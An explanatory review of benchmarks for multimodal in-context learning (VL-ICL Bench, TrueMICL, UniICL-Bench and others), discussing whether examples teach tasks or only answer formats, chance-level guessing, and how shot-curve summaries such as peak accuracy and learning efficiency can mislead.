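A good score for recognizing a task is also a poor guide to how well a model learns from examples. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that these two abilities compete while a language model is being trained, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

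The two distinctions do not match exactly. The "4 ? 6" puzzle can't be solved without the pairing of pictures and answers, so recognition in the strict sense isn't enough. But the model can already add and only has to choose among familiar operations. Pan and colleagues concede that apparent task learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the examples to concepts from its training.

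### Results on newer models

Zong and colleagues used models that are now old. Later studies have not scored newer models' answers both ways on the same tests, but several offer relevant evidence.

Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o four or eight examples on two groups of tests. The examples improved its scores considerably on the first group, which contained captioning, four collections of questions about photographs, and VL-ICL Bench. The second group contained newer tests of skills such as mathematics, reading text in images, and interpreting medical pictures. GPT-4o already scored high on these without examples, and adding them made little difference.

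GPT-4o's gains on captions and photographs don't necessarily contradict Zong and colleagues, because Xu and colleagues scored these tests differently from most of the newer ones. They used CIDEr for the captions. For the photographs, they gave full credit when at least three of ten annotators had written exactly the model's answer. On most of the newer tests, they used softer matching to remove the effect of answer formats. GPT-4o therefore gained most where the score depended most on wording, except on VL-ICL Bench, where the gains have another explanation because the tasks depend on the examples. The pattern is imperfect, since two of the medical tests used a word-overlap score that also penalises extra words.

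Huang and colleagues tested later models, including Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used the dataset's own matching rules to score answers on OK-VQA, whose questions about photographs require outside knowledge. For M³CoT, whose questions take several steps of reasoning, they used GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Model | OK-VQA, no examples | OK-VQA, best with examples | M³CoT, no examples | M³CoT, best with examples |
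|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 20.1% | 44.0% | 42.5% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.5% | 50.5% | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.7% | 62.7% | 63.0% | 60.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 57.2% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 59.9% |

Ten of the 12 models tested on OK-VQA improved with examples. On the three tests scored by a judge, examples helped in only 15 of 42 comparisons, and never by more than 3.3 points. Even these figures overstate the benefit, because each comparison uses the highest of the scores with one, two, four and eight examples, which turns some random variation into apparent gains. The datasets differ in more than their scoring, so this is not a clean repeat of the VizWiz experiment, but the large gains again appeared where the score depended on the answer's wording. OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS2 gained little or nothing when Huang and colleagues took the examples from a different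 dataset, which also suggests that the gains come from learning the answer format.

There is also evidence from models without instruction tuning, which might be expected to need examples more. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a family of small models on text and images together and tested them on 21 standard benchmarks. Three examples raised the largest model's average by 2.4 points but did not raise the smallest model's. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, so it could not lose points by phrasing an answer badly. That makes format a less likely explanation for the gains on those questions. The gains were largest on spatial reasoning, while on tests of reading and recognition the examples had no effect or lowered scores. But the researchers cut the limit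 for each image from 1,536 tokens to 512 to fit the examples into the prompt, so the models may have read text less well only because the images were less detailed.

*What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) compared seven models on three captioning benchmarks. The models attended mainly to the text of the examples, as one would expect if they were picking up a style. Instruction tuning improved instruction following but could make models rely less on the examples.

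The Princeton study of training priors tested the format explanation more directly. If examples only teach a model how to answer, accuracy should rise about equally on all images that share a question and a set of possible answers. With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on images altered to contradict its expectations, such as an animal with the wrong number of legs, and 2.9 points on ordinary images. This difference somewhat overstates the effect of the examples, because accuracy on the ordinary images was already near its ceiling. But all five of the study's tasks ask Case I questions, such as how many legs an animal has or what colour it is, and a gain of 27 points on them is hard to attribute to format. Smaller versions of the model gained less and more evenly, which the researchers interpret as format learning. Examples can therefore help even when the question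 is clear, but ordinary photographs offer few chances to see them do more than teach the format.

### Whether learning the format counts

Zong and colleagues acknowledge that learning the expected format is a kind of in-context learning, though perhaps not the kind people expect a question-answering test to measure. Learning the format is also useful. If a program stores a model's answers in a database, a correct answer in the wrong form may be worthless, and for that purpose the 0.5% that IDEFICS scored on MathVista is more informative than the 22.5%. A newspaper that wants captions in its house style may find it easier to supply five captions than to describe the style.

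A one-sentence instruction can often convey a simple answer format as well as examples can: "Answer in one or two words, and write 'Unanswerable' if the photograph does not show it." Older models didn't always follow such instructions. Huang and colleagues found that OpenFlamingo tended to overlook its formatting instruction when it saw many examples in a different format. Newer instruction-tuned models follow these instructions better, and FewMMBench found that they gain little from examples when the question states the task. When examples raise these models' scores by showing the answer format, the gain may show only that the prompt lacked a formatting instruction.

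More seriously, the score can mislead people. Someone who saw IDEFICS go from 0.5% to 21% on a mathematics test might reasonably conclude that it had learned some mathematics from eight examples. Reporting strict and lenient scores side by side would prevent that, and the difference between them would show how many points the model lost because of wording. Testers can also show the format in the baseline prompt, as Flamingo's "zero-shot" prompts did with two examples without pictures. Format is therefore a less convincing explanation for Flamingo's further gains with four or 32 full examples, although two examples may not have taught it everything about the wording.

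## Tasks that cannot be solved without the examples

Newer benchmarks use queries whose correct answer depends on the examples, so that they test more than whether a model has learned the answer format. One way is to hide the rule, as in the arithmetic puzzle "4 ? 6", where the model must infer from the examples which operation the question mark stands for.

Besides hiding the rule, designers can invent names. If the demonstrations call a lion a "slation", a model has to work out from the prompt what the word refers to, however much it learned about lions in training. Researchers call this fast binding. Designers can also ask about a relation that only the demonstrations reveal. A model might see pairs of photographs, each pair labelled with one of two made-up words, and have to work out that one word means "same kind of thing" and the other "different kinds".

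A simple way to check whether a task needs its examples is to replace them, keep the query the same, and see whether the correct answer can change. If it never does, a model may be able to answer from its training or the instruction. Several tasks in these benchmarks fail this check.

### The ten tasks of VL-ICL Bench

Zong and colleagues combined all three methods in a collection small enough to run with little compute, with 1,760 test queries and 1.82 gigabytes of data. Their project page still lists an earlier set of eight tasks, without Fast Counting and Fast Attribute Matching.

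| What it tests | Task | Query | Correct output | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast binding | Fast Open MiniImageNet | A photograph of an object | Its made-up name | 200 |
| Task induction | Operator Induction | One picture with two digits and a question mark | The result of the hidden operation | 60 |
| Task induction | CLEVR Count Induction | A scene and an attribute, such as "color: red" | The number of matching objects | 200 |
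| Fine perception | TextOCR | An image with a red box around some text | The text in the box | 200 |
| Reasoning over several images | Interleaved Operator Induction | Two pictures with one digit each | The result of the hidden operation | 60 |
| Reasoning over several images | Fast Matching MiniImageNet | Two photographs | A made-up word for "same kind" or "different kinds" | 400 |
| Image output | Text-to-Image Fast MiniImageNet | A made-up name | An image of what it names | 200 |
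| Image output | CoBSAT | A word, such as "pink" | An image that combines the word with something the example images share | 200 |
| Image output | Fast Counting | A made-up number word and an object | An image with that many of the object | 40 |
| Image output | Fast Attribute Matching | An object and a made-up word for an attribute | An image of the object with that attribute | 200 |

The naming task comes from the Frozen project at DeepMind, which gave objects in photographs invented names such as "dax" and "perpo". Each episode has two kinds of object and two names. Zong and colleagues also ran a version with the real names. With no examples, GPT-4V named 48% of the objects correctly in that version and IDEFICS-80B 30.5%, while every model scored zero with the invented names. A common mistake was to give the real name instead of the invented one, though models did this less often with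 more examples.

CLEVR Count Induction uses computer-generated scenes of simple solids that differ in size, shape, colour and material. The question gives only an attribute and its value, and the answer is a number, so the model has to infer that it should count. With few or no examples, models often rephrased the question or replied that the object was present. Zong and colleagues concede that a model could do both this task and TextOCR without examples if the question described the task fully. For TextOCR, they used the largest piece of text in each image and left out text marked as rotated.

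In Interleaved Operator Induction, each digit has its own picture. This makes the digits easier to read, but the model has to combine two images before it can calculate. Some models joined the digits, so that 1 and 2 became 12. Fast Matching MiniImageNet also has two images in each example and query, so even a 4-shot prompt contains ten images.

### When the answer is a picture

*Can MLLMs Perform Text-to-Image In-Context Learning?* (Zeng, Kang and colleagues, 2024) presented CoBSAT as the first dataset for in-context learning in which a model receives text and must answer with an image. Zong and colleagues later used it as one of their ten tasks.

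In object-inference tasks, the text gives a property such as colour or texture, and the model must find the object common to the pictures. For example, an episode could show "red" with a picture of a red car, then "blue" with a picture of a blue car, and end with "pink". The model should draw a pink car. In attribute-inference tasks, the text gives the object and the model must find the common property. *ImageGen-CoT* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "book" and "apple" go with pictures of a leather book and a leather apple, and "box" calls for a leather box. Its method has the model write this pattern down before it draws.

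CoBSAT has ten tasks, and Zeng and colleagues collected 100 images for each. In one colour task, the images show every combination of ten colours and ten objects, such as a leaf, a hat and a cup. The right answer to the query "pink" could therefore be any of the ten objects, depending on the demonstrations. Copying a red car from the demonstrations would also fail, because the object would be right but the colour wrong.

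A program can't check a generated picture by comparing it with a reference, since many different pictures of a pink car would be correct. Zong and colleagues instead used a second model, LLaVA-Next, as a judge. They asked this vision-language model, which has 7 billion parameters, a yes-or-no question about whether each picture contained a certain concept.

CoBSAT also scores the two halves of each answer separately, which helps explain the failures. With eight examples, 82% of the pictures from Emu1-Gen had the property or object that the examples shared, but only 17% had the one the query asked for, and 9.7% had both. The model was largely repeating what it had seen. SEED-LLaMA-14B had the opposite problem when given no examples: 82.7% of its pictures matched the query, but only 15.2% matched the half that the examples would have shown. These figures depend on a small model that judges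 the pictures by answering yes-or-no questions, and it may say yes too readily.

### TrueMICL's five principles

Chen, Liu and colleagues built TrueMICL to test the learning of new tasks, not the recognition of familiar ones. Chen and colleagues set five requirements for its tasks:

1. **Context dependency:** Nobody should be able to solve the task without the images in the demonstrations.
2. **Novelty:** The relation between image and text should be rare in the data used to train models.
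3. **Perceivable visual information:** The model should be able to see accurately what it needs in each image.
4. **Compatibility with the backbone:** The task should not exceed the abilities of the language model inside the vision-language model.
5. **Configurability and extensibility:** The designers should be able to generate more items at other levels of difficulty.

The third and fourth principles address errors like the misread digit in the arithmetic puzzle. If the images are easy to read and the arithmetic is simple, a wrong answer more likely means that the model failed to learn from the examples. Chen and colleagues, for instance, took CLEVR counting from VL-ICL Bench but removed the size and material attributes because models had trouble distinguishing them.

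| Type | Task | What the model has to work out | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | Operator Induction | Which operation the question mark stands for | 100 |
| Mathematical reasoning | Clock Math | What to do with the numbers on a clock | 100 |
| Concept binding | Outlier Detection | Which feature counts as the outlier among shapes in two colours | 100 |
| Concept binding | CLEVR Count | That the answer is a count of matching objects | 100 |
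| Pattern finding | Sudoku | Which digits complete the grid | 100 |
| Pattern finding | Palindromic Number | Which digits complete a number that reads the same both ways | 100 |
| Novel concept | Character Classification | Which unfamiliar name goes with which film character | 50 |

Each task also has a pool of 30 items for demonstrations. Film stills were scarce, so Character Classification has only 50 test items. Chen and colleagues chose pictures from after the models' training cutoff and gave the characters names that were new to the models.

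In Clock Math, each picture shows a clock face with hands pointing at two numbers, and the model must infer from the demonstrations what to do with them. If the hands point at 3 and 4 in one demonstration and the answer is 12, and they point at 2 and 5 in another and the answer is 10, the model should conclude that it has to multiply. For a query with hands at 6 and 2, the answer is then 12. Anyone who saw only the query would probably tell the time. The numbers are legible and the multiplication is easy, but clocks in training data are rarely labeled with the product of two numbers. The designers can also change the operation, so that the same clock has a different answer.

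Chen and colleagues used a short instruction to learn from the demonstrations and give only the answer. When they gave Qwen2-VL a fuller prompt to learn the operation performed on the numbers, its accuracy barely changed. They also tested 20 people, who generally failed the tasks without demonstrations and did better with them.

### UniICL-Bench and the case against multiple choice

*UniICL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by what the demonstrations contribute to the solution. Its benchmark has 1,250 episodes in 15 subtasks, arranged in six levels inspired by research on how people process information.

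| Level | What the demonstrations contribute | Subtasks and number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | They point out the visual detail that matters | Visual Grounding (100), Attribute Recognition (100), Image Manipulation (50) |
| Imitation | They supply a style or structure to reproduce | Style-Aware Caption (100), Scene Reasoning (100), Instructional Generation (50) |
| Conception | They tie new words to new visual concepts | Fast Concept Mapping (100), Fast Concept Generation (100) |
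| Deduction | They form the earlier steps of a sequence | World-Aware Planning (100), Chain-of-Editing (50) |
| Analogy | They share a hidden transformation to carry over | Analogical Inference (100), Analogical Editing (50) |
| Discernment | They convey standards of judgement, with short reasons | Aesthetic Assessment (100), Forgery Detection (100), Visual Refinement (50) |

Six of the subtasks require the model to produce or edit an image. In Visual Refinement, the model improves a degraded picture, and in Chain-of-Editing, it continues a series of edits.

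Only some of the 15 subtasks in UniICL-Bench need their examples. Without any, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 83.0% on World-Aware Planning and averaged 80.5% on the two Perception subtasks that have text answers. Analogical Inference depends on examples much more, because its demonstrations share a rule that the instructions don't state. The same model scored 40.9% there without examples and up to 84.4% with them.

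Xu and colleagues let models answer freely because they think multiple choice can turn learning from examples into "option matching". A model may choose an option because answers of that kind are often right, or because its wording hints that it is correct, without working out what the demonstrations have in common. Checking four options against the examples is also easier than producing the right answer, and random guessing still scores 25% on average.

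Open-ended answers are harder to mark, so Xu and colleagues used a language model or another specialised model as the judge. They compared its scores with the preferences of 15 people, who saw two models' outputs for 350 episodes without knowing which model had produced which. For each subtask with a subjective score, the rank correlation between the automatic scores and people's preferences was between 0.81 and 0.91. BERTScore, a common automatic measure of text similarity, would have been a poor substitute on Scene Reasoning, where its correlation with the judge was −0.016.

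### What a guess is worth

A model that scores zero without examples can still gain points from them by guessing. In Zong and colleagues' naming task, the demonstrations contain two made-up names, one of which is right, so a model that copies either name at random scores about 50% without looking at the pictures. Zong and colleagues describe the chance rate as effectively zero because the model can write any word, but this is true only without the demonstrations.

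For the arithmetic puzzle, always adding earns slightly more than a third of the points, because two operations sometimes give the same result. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, addition and subtraction agree for the ten with 0 in second place, and addition and multiplication agree for 0 ? 0 and 2 ? 2. Over all pairs and operations, always adding would score

$$\frac{100 + 10 + 2}{300} \approx 37.3\%$$

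A model that read the digits well and treated every question mark as a plus would typically get 22 or 23 of the benchmark's 60 queries right. Without examples, IDEFICS2 and InternLM-XComposer2.5 both scored 36.7% on Operator Induction, which is 22 out of 60. On the version with two pictures, those two models and LLaVA-OneVision-72B all scored 38.3%, or 23 out of 60. These scores match what a model would get by always adding, but they don't prove that the models did so.

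The next table compares the published results with these levels. It covers the 16 models that Zong and colleagues tested on tasks with text answers and uses each model's best score at any number of shots, which favours the models.

| Task | Guessing level | Models at or below it | Models up to 15 points above | Models more than 15 points above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Open MiniImageNet | 50% | 5 | 7 | 4 |
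| Operator Induction | 37% | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Interleaved Operator Induction | 37% | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Fast Matching MiniImageNet | 50% | 12 | 3 | 1 |

On the naming task, examples raised OpenFlamingo's accuracy from 0% to 58.2%, but copying names at random would account for most of that gain. A model that has learned some of the names can also score near 50%, if it gives the real-world name for the other objects. Only GPT-4V, Mantis, InternLM-XComposer2.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-72B (98.7%) scored well above chance.

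The clearest case is LongVA on the matching task. It scored exactly 50.0% with one, two, four and five examples, with all three random seeds. A model that gave the same word for every pair would get this score if half the pairs matched, and LongVA was probably doing that. Its learning efficiency was nevertheless 45 points, the second highest of the 16 models on this task and ahead of GPT-4V. Learning efficiency measures how far a model's scores with examples lie above its score without them.

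Models can also do much worse than chance, because they write freely and may never use either of the permitted words. Zong and colleagues note this in a comparison of three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision that marks the chance level. The two smaller versions did worse than chance on the matching task and the two-picture puzzle as the number of examples grew. The main results table doesn't include chance levels, so readers have to work them out.

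In the text-to-image naming task, a model that reproduced one of the example pictures at random should satisfy the judge about half the time. Emu2-Gen had the best result in the original tests, but it scored only 37.0%. A low score doesn't show that a model learned nothing, because it may reflect poor drawing as much as a failure to learn the name.

### Tasks that give the answer away

Sudoku is the clearest violation of TrueMICL's first principle, that a task should not be solvable without the examples. Without any examples, Qwen2-VL solved 88% of the grids and GPT-4o solved 94%. The rules of Sudoku appear all over the internet, and a partly filled grid determines the missing digits, whatever the examples contain. Including Sudoku raises Qwen2-VL's mean score without examples from 27.8% over the other six tasks to 36.4% over all seven.

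Chen and colleagues made a harder version of a Sudoku task, on which GPT-4o scored 0% without examples and 91% with four. They say such grids can be made harder by removing more digits or by adding unstated rules about where numbers may go. Only the unstated rules would make the examples necessary, since a grid with fewer digits is still an ordinary Sudoku.

Models can also partly solve other TrueMICL tasks without the examples, though less often. On palindromic numbers, all four models scored between 28% and 33%, presumably because a model may notice symmetry on its own. The three open models scored 39% to 50% on Outlier Detection, as one would expect when a picture has only two shapes and colours to choose from. The scores of 21% to 24% on Character Classification are more puzzling, because the names were supposed to be new to the models, and a model that had to invent a name would score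 zero. Perhaps the questions listed a few names to choose from.

Models also seem to have been able to guess some answers in UniICL-Bench. Its Fast Concept Mapping task uses unfamiliar words and avoids multiple choice, yet all 11 models in the main results scored between 20% and 24% without examples, about what they would get by guessing among four or five answers. The smaller InternVL3.5 model never scored above 24% with any number of examples, so it apparently learned none of the new words.

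In VL-ICL Bench, the instruction can reveal the task. Zong and colleagues used their most detailed instructions in the main experiments, and the one for TextOCR tells the model to answer with the text inside the red box, so the model doesn't need examples to work out the task. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 48.5% on TextOCR without examples and at most 51.7% with them. Scores on TextOCR could be much lower with a shorter instruction or none. The detailed instruction doesn't help every model equally. BAGEL, the open model on which Xu and colleagues built their own, rose from 13.5% without examples to 56.5% with them.

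Xu and colleagues report that BAGEL scored 70% on Fast Counting without examples, even though it had to draw a number of objects given by a made-up word. The words stand for counts from one to four, so a model that always drew the same number would score 25% if each count were equally common. Either the counts are uneven or the judge accepted wrong pictures, and in both cases BAGEL's best score with examples, 75%, is almost no evidence that it learned from them. The task also has only 40 queries, so each one is worth 2.5 percentage points.

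A model may also have seen the test items in training. Xu and colleagues trained a model on 766,868 episodes covering 14 of UniICL-Bench's 15 subtasks, so they deleted exact duplicates. In subtasks where they chose demonstrations by similarity, they also removed training items that resembled a test item too closely. This keeps the individual answers out of the training data, but the model was still trained on the same kinds of task. Its high score on the benchmark is weaker evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar task than the same score from a model without that training.

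### Artificial tasks and practical ones

The main criticism of these benchmarks is that success on tasks few people need, such as multiplying the numbers a clock's hands point to, may be weak evidence of how well a model would do practical work. When a hospital or an engineering firm teaches a model by example, the rules are usually vaguer, the images are more cluttered, and the model already has some knowledge of the subject.

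The designers' main answer is that the tasks are artificial for a reason. Zong and colleagues use made-up names to separate what a model learns from the examples from what it already knows. Practical tasks mix the two. In the naming task, IDEFICS-80B reached 94.7% with real names and examples, but only 62.5% with made-up names. Someone who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate what the examples had taught it.

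Made-up names have a drawback, though. A model that outputs "lion" when the prompt calls the animal a "slation" may have picked up the new name from the examples but still given the correct one it learned in training. Practical tasks seldom require a false name for a familiar thing. They more often introduce a name for something unfamiliar, such as a firm's own part number, which may be easier. Chen and colleagues come closer to that case with their film characters, but the task goes out of date quickly because the films may be in later models' training data. They say that anyone can replace the pictures with newer ones.

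One response to the criticism that the tasks are too simple is that they can be extended. Designers could replace the digits in the arithmetic tasks with arbitrary symbols, or replace shape and colour with harder features such as texture. The tasks would then be more difficult, but not necessarily more practical. The change might also weaken the third principle, since a model could fail because it can't recognise a texture rather than because it can't learn from the examples.

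Seven of Xu and colleagues' subtasks use photographs from public collections, and the items for judging beauty come from AVA, a set of photographs rated by people. Among these, Analogical Inference best addresses the criticism because it combines natural images with examples that clearly matter. But the subtasks on new words use synthetic images. The SMMILE benchmark goes further in using realistic material by building its episodes from medical cases.

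Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over from one kind of task to another. After training on the UniICL episodes, which contain no such arithmetic puzzles, BAGEL's best score on Operator Induction rose from 25.0% to 81.7%. Part of that gain did not depend on examples, because its score without any rose from 0% to 38.3%, which is what a model would score by always adding. The rest is probably learning from the prompt. This is still transfer between benchmarks, however, and a convincing test would compare models' scores on these puzzles with their success at office work taught by example.

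Until someone makes that comparison, failures are more informative than successes. A model that reads "1 ? 3" correctly but can't infer addition from eight examples should not be expected to pick up an engineering convention from a few finished calculations. A model that solves every clock problem has shown only that it can find a simple rule when the pictures contain little else. In the riprap problem, the examples would differ in pipe size, flow, units and the part of the chart the engineer used, and the model would have to notice that what matters is where the curve ends.

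## Scoring accuracy as the number of examples grows

Testers run a few-shot benchmark several times on the same queries, with more demonstrations in the prompt each time, often 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The shot curve plots accuracy against the number of demonstrations, or shots. In their main tables, papers usually reduce each curve to three numbers. Zero-shot accuracy is the score without demonstrations. Peak accuracy is the highest score at any number of shots, normally including zero, so if demonstrations only make a model worse, its peak is its zero-shot accuracy. Learning efficiency is the average height of the curve above zero-shot accuracy, and it is negative if the demonstrations lower accuracy on average.

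Xu and colleagues, who built UniICL-Bench, calculate learning efficiency with the trapezoid rule:

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(P_i-P_0)+(P_{i-1}-P_0)}{2}\,(k_i-k_{i-1})$$

Here $k_i$ is a number of shots in the test, $P_i$ is the accuracy at that number, $P_0$ is the zero-shot accuracy and $K$ is the largest number of shots. The measure is the area between the accuracy curve, drawn with straight lines between neighbouring points, and the zero-shot level, divided by the range of shots. Zong and colleagues define it in words for VL-ICL Bench, and the formula reproduces their published figures.

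### Two models with the same peak

Suppose two invented models take the same test.

| Shots | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 30% |
| 4 | 50% | 45% |
| 8 | 30% | 60% |

Model A gains 30, 50, 40 and 20 points over its zero-shot score, and Model B gains 10, 20, 35 and 50 over its own. Between two and four shots, for example, Model A's gain averages 45 points, so the area under its gain curve across that two-shot interval is 90.

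| Strip | Width | Area for Model A | Area for Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 shot | 1 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 to 2 shots | 1 | 40 | 15 |
| 2 to 4 shots | 2 | 90 | 55 |
| 4 to 8 shots | 4 | 120 | 170 |
| Total | 8 | 265 | 245 |
| Learning efficiency (total divided by 8) | | 33.1 | 30.6 |

Both models start at 10% and peak at 60%, and Model A has slightly higher efficiency. But Model A loses half its accuracy after the second example, while Model B is still improving at the eighth, where it is twice as accurate as Model A. Model A is therefore the better choice for someone with two examples, and Model B for someone with eight.

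Xu and colleagues sensibly advise reading peak and efficiency together, because a model can have a high peak and still gain little from additional shots. But here the difference doesn't show even in the two numbers together, so benchmark papers need to report accuracy at every number of shots. Zong and colleagues do this in their appendix, which lets readers check the summaries.

### How the summary numbers can mislead

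Learning efficiency depends on the largest number of examples tested, so efficiencies from tests with different ranges are not comparable. In *Parallel In-context Learning for Large Vision Language Models*, Yamaguchi, Chijiwa and colleagues (2026) ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision on the part of MIBench where models learn a task from demonstrations. The model scored 0% with no examples, 56.9% with eight, 58.2% with 16 and 58.9% with 32. By the trapezoid rule, its efficiency is 28.5 points if the test ends at eight examples and 50.8 points if it ends at 32, even though the last 24 examples added only two points of accuracy.

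Models with high zero-shot accuracy also have less room to score well on efficiency. Zong and colleagues point out that zero-shot accuracy and efficiency can add up to at most 100%. The trapezoid rule makes the real limit slightly lower. On an eight-shot test, a model that jumped from 0% to 100% after one example and stayed there would have an efficiency of 93.75 points, because the rule treats the jump as a gradual rise between zero and one shot.

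A model's peak accuracy over several tasks depends on whether testers average the tasks before or after finding the peak. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has an average peak of 73.5% on the UniICL-Bench tasks with text answers. Xu and colleagues seem to have averaged the curves of the six levels and taken the highest point of the result. Averaging each level's own peak would give 77.5%. For VL-ICL Bench, they follow Zong and colleagues and average the separate peaks. This favours models whose best number of examples differs from task to task, but a user would have to know that number in advance to get the same accuracy.

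A paper can also list a peak score under a different number of shots from the one that produced it. In a comparison on the VL-ICL Bench naming task, *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 78% for GPT-4V at four shots. In the original results, GPT-4V scored 56% with four shots and 78% with five.

Full curves need checking too. Zong and colleagues report two curves for LLaVA-Next on the naming task, both with the detailed instruction. The curves match up to two shots, but at four shots accuracy is 37.2% on one and 0.0% on the other. Learning efficiency is 29.4 points on the first curve and 14.6 on the second. Zong and colleagues don't explain the difference.

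### Choosing the best number of shots on the test queries

Peak accuracy tends to be inflated because the tester picks the highest score across shot counts after seeing the test results. Suppose a model would answer half of all possible queries correctly whether it saw one, two, four or eight examples. On a test with 60 queries, each measured score will typically be several points above or below 50%. If the four errors were independent, the highest score would be about 57% on average. The real inflation is smaller because the same queries are used at each shot count, so some of the errors are shared. But it grows with the number of shot counts tried, so a model tested at ten of them has an advantage over one tested at four.

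Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, report accuracy at the "optimal" number of examples for each dataset. They describe a pool of demonstrations and a test set, but no separate queries for choosing that number. On DrugOOD Assay, where the task is to predict whether a molecule binds to a target, random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 50.0% without examples to 55.0% at its best, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 48.0% to 55.5%. With 200 test images, gains of this size could easily come from picking the best of several noisy scores. Jiang and colleagues note the high variance on this dataset and say that Gemini didn't benefit substantially. The selection effect is far too small to explain Gemini's gain of 38 points on EuroSAT, a test of recognising land use in satellite images.

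A user can reasonably choose the number of shots, as long as they choose it with one set of queries and measure accuracy with another, or decide on the number before the test.

### Small test sets

Even a score at a fixed number of shots is only an estimate. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent queries, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

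With 60 queries and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so the measured score will be within 13 points of the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many queries. It is 5 points with 100 queries, 3.5 with 200 and 2.5 with 400.

The two arithmetic tasks in VL-ICL Bench have 60 queries each. BAGEL's best score on the version with two pictures fell from 65.0% to 55.0% after training on the UniICL episodes, a difference of six queries. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 9 points, so the drop doesn't establish that the training hurt. Most tasks in UniICL-Bench have 100 episodes and the rest have 50, so differences of a few points on a single task mean little there as well.

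GPT-4V's scores on VL-ICL Bench seem to be based on even fewer queries. Its results on the arithmetic puzzle were 24%, 66%, 84%, 92% and 92%. Each of these percentages gives a whole number of correct answers out of 50 queries, but none does out of 60 (24% of 60 is 14.4). GPT-4V's scores also lack the error margins given for the other models.

Those margins are standard deviations over three random seeds, which changed the examples but not the queries. LLaVA-OneVision-72B's zero-shot score of 33.33% on the arithmetic puzzle has a margin of 0.00 because its prompts were the same for every seed, even though the standard error from having only 60 queries is about 6 points. The margins do measure how much a score varies with the choice of examples. With eight examples, InternLM-XComposer2 scored 28.9% on the same puzzle, with a standard deviation of 19.8 points.

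Jiang and colleagues measured the other source of error by bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 new test sets of the same size from the original one, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the score on each. The spread of these scores measures how much the result depends on which queries are in the test, but not how much it depends on which demonstrations are in the prompt. A full estimate of the error has to vary both.

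### What the curves in VL-ICL Bench looked like

An ideal solver's accuracy on the arithmetic puzzle would barely rise after the first example. One example with random digits is enough about 92% of the time to identify the operation that the question mark stands for. A model that read the digits and calculated correctly would therefore score about 96% with one example, including lucky guesses, but GPT-4V needed four examples to reach 92%.

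Most other models were much worse, and many lost accuracy when given examples. All 16 models tested on tasks with text answers scored zero without examples on the naming and matching tasks, so examples couldn't lower those scores. On the other four tasks, learning efficiency was negative in 23 of 64 cases, 11 of them on the arithmetic puzzle with two pictures. Those 11 drops are partly due to the starting score, since a model could get almost 40% on that puzzle without examples by always adding.

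Repeating an example can help as much as adding new ones. Qwen-VL-Chat scored 0.5% on the naming task with one shot and 62.5% when the same shot appeared three times. Repetition adds no new information, so the gains from the first few shots may partly reflect how well a model learns from what it has already seen. On the arithmetic puzzle, where different examples are more useful, three copies raised the score only from 10.0% to 11.7%.

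Zong and colleagues also found that zero-shot performance was a poor predictor of few-shot ability. Of seven models, LLaVA-Next had the highest zero-shot scores on MathVista and COCO and the second highest on VizWiz. On VL-ICL Bench, only Otter ranked worse on average by peak accuracy, and no model ranked worse by learning efficiency. On the task of reading text inside a red box, LLaVA-Next's accuracy fell from 24.7% with no examples to 0.8% with one.

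The more recent *ICL-R* (2026) shows a similar contrast on ordinary tasks. LLaVA-v1.6, a version of the same model, scored 70.0% on the photograph questions of VQAv2 without examples and 68.0% with eight, while Idefics-9B rose from 42.8% to 54.8%. On captions, Idefics-9B started behind LLaVA-v1.6 and finished well ahead. The gains probably come mostly from learning the answer format, but the models' zero-shot ranking didn't predict them.

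### Whether larger models learn better

Zong and colleagues compared versions of LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They report that only the largest improved on every task with more examples, and suggest that this ability appears above a threshold size. On the naming task, the three models' best scores were 41.3%, 49.5% and 98.7%. On the two-picture puzzle, the smallest model's score fell from 13.3% with no examples to 1.7% with eight, and the middle model's fell from 38.3% to 20.6%.

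The full results support only the weaker claim that the largest model's best score with examples was above its zero-shot score on all six tasks. On the arithmetic puzzle, it rose from 33.3% to 75.6% with one example, then fell to 57.8% with eight. Its scores for reading text stayed between 48.5% and 51.7%. GPT-4V, IDEFICS-80B and Phi-3-Vision, which has only about 4 billion parameters, also had positive learning efficiency on all six tasks. InternLM-XComposer2.5, with 7 billion parameters, reached 91.0% on the naming task. Size helped within the LLaVA-OneVision family, but training evidently matters too.

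Wu and colleagues found a more gradual pattern in their family of small models, where examples began to help as model size increased. Their results also suggest that in-context learning improves with more training data.

### Results on newer models

On UniICL-Bench, models still differ widely in how examples affect their accuracy. On the tasks with text answers, Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 63.3% without examples to 75.6% with eight. Ovis-U1, a model that both interprets and generates images, fell from 47.4% to 31.5%.

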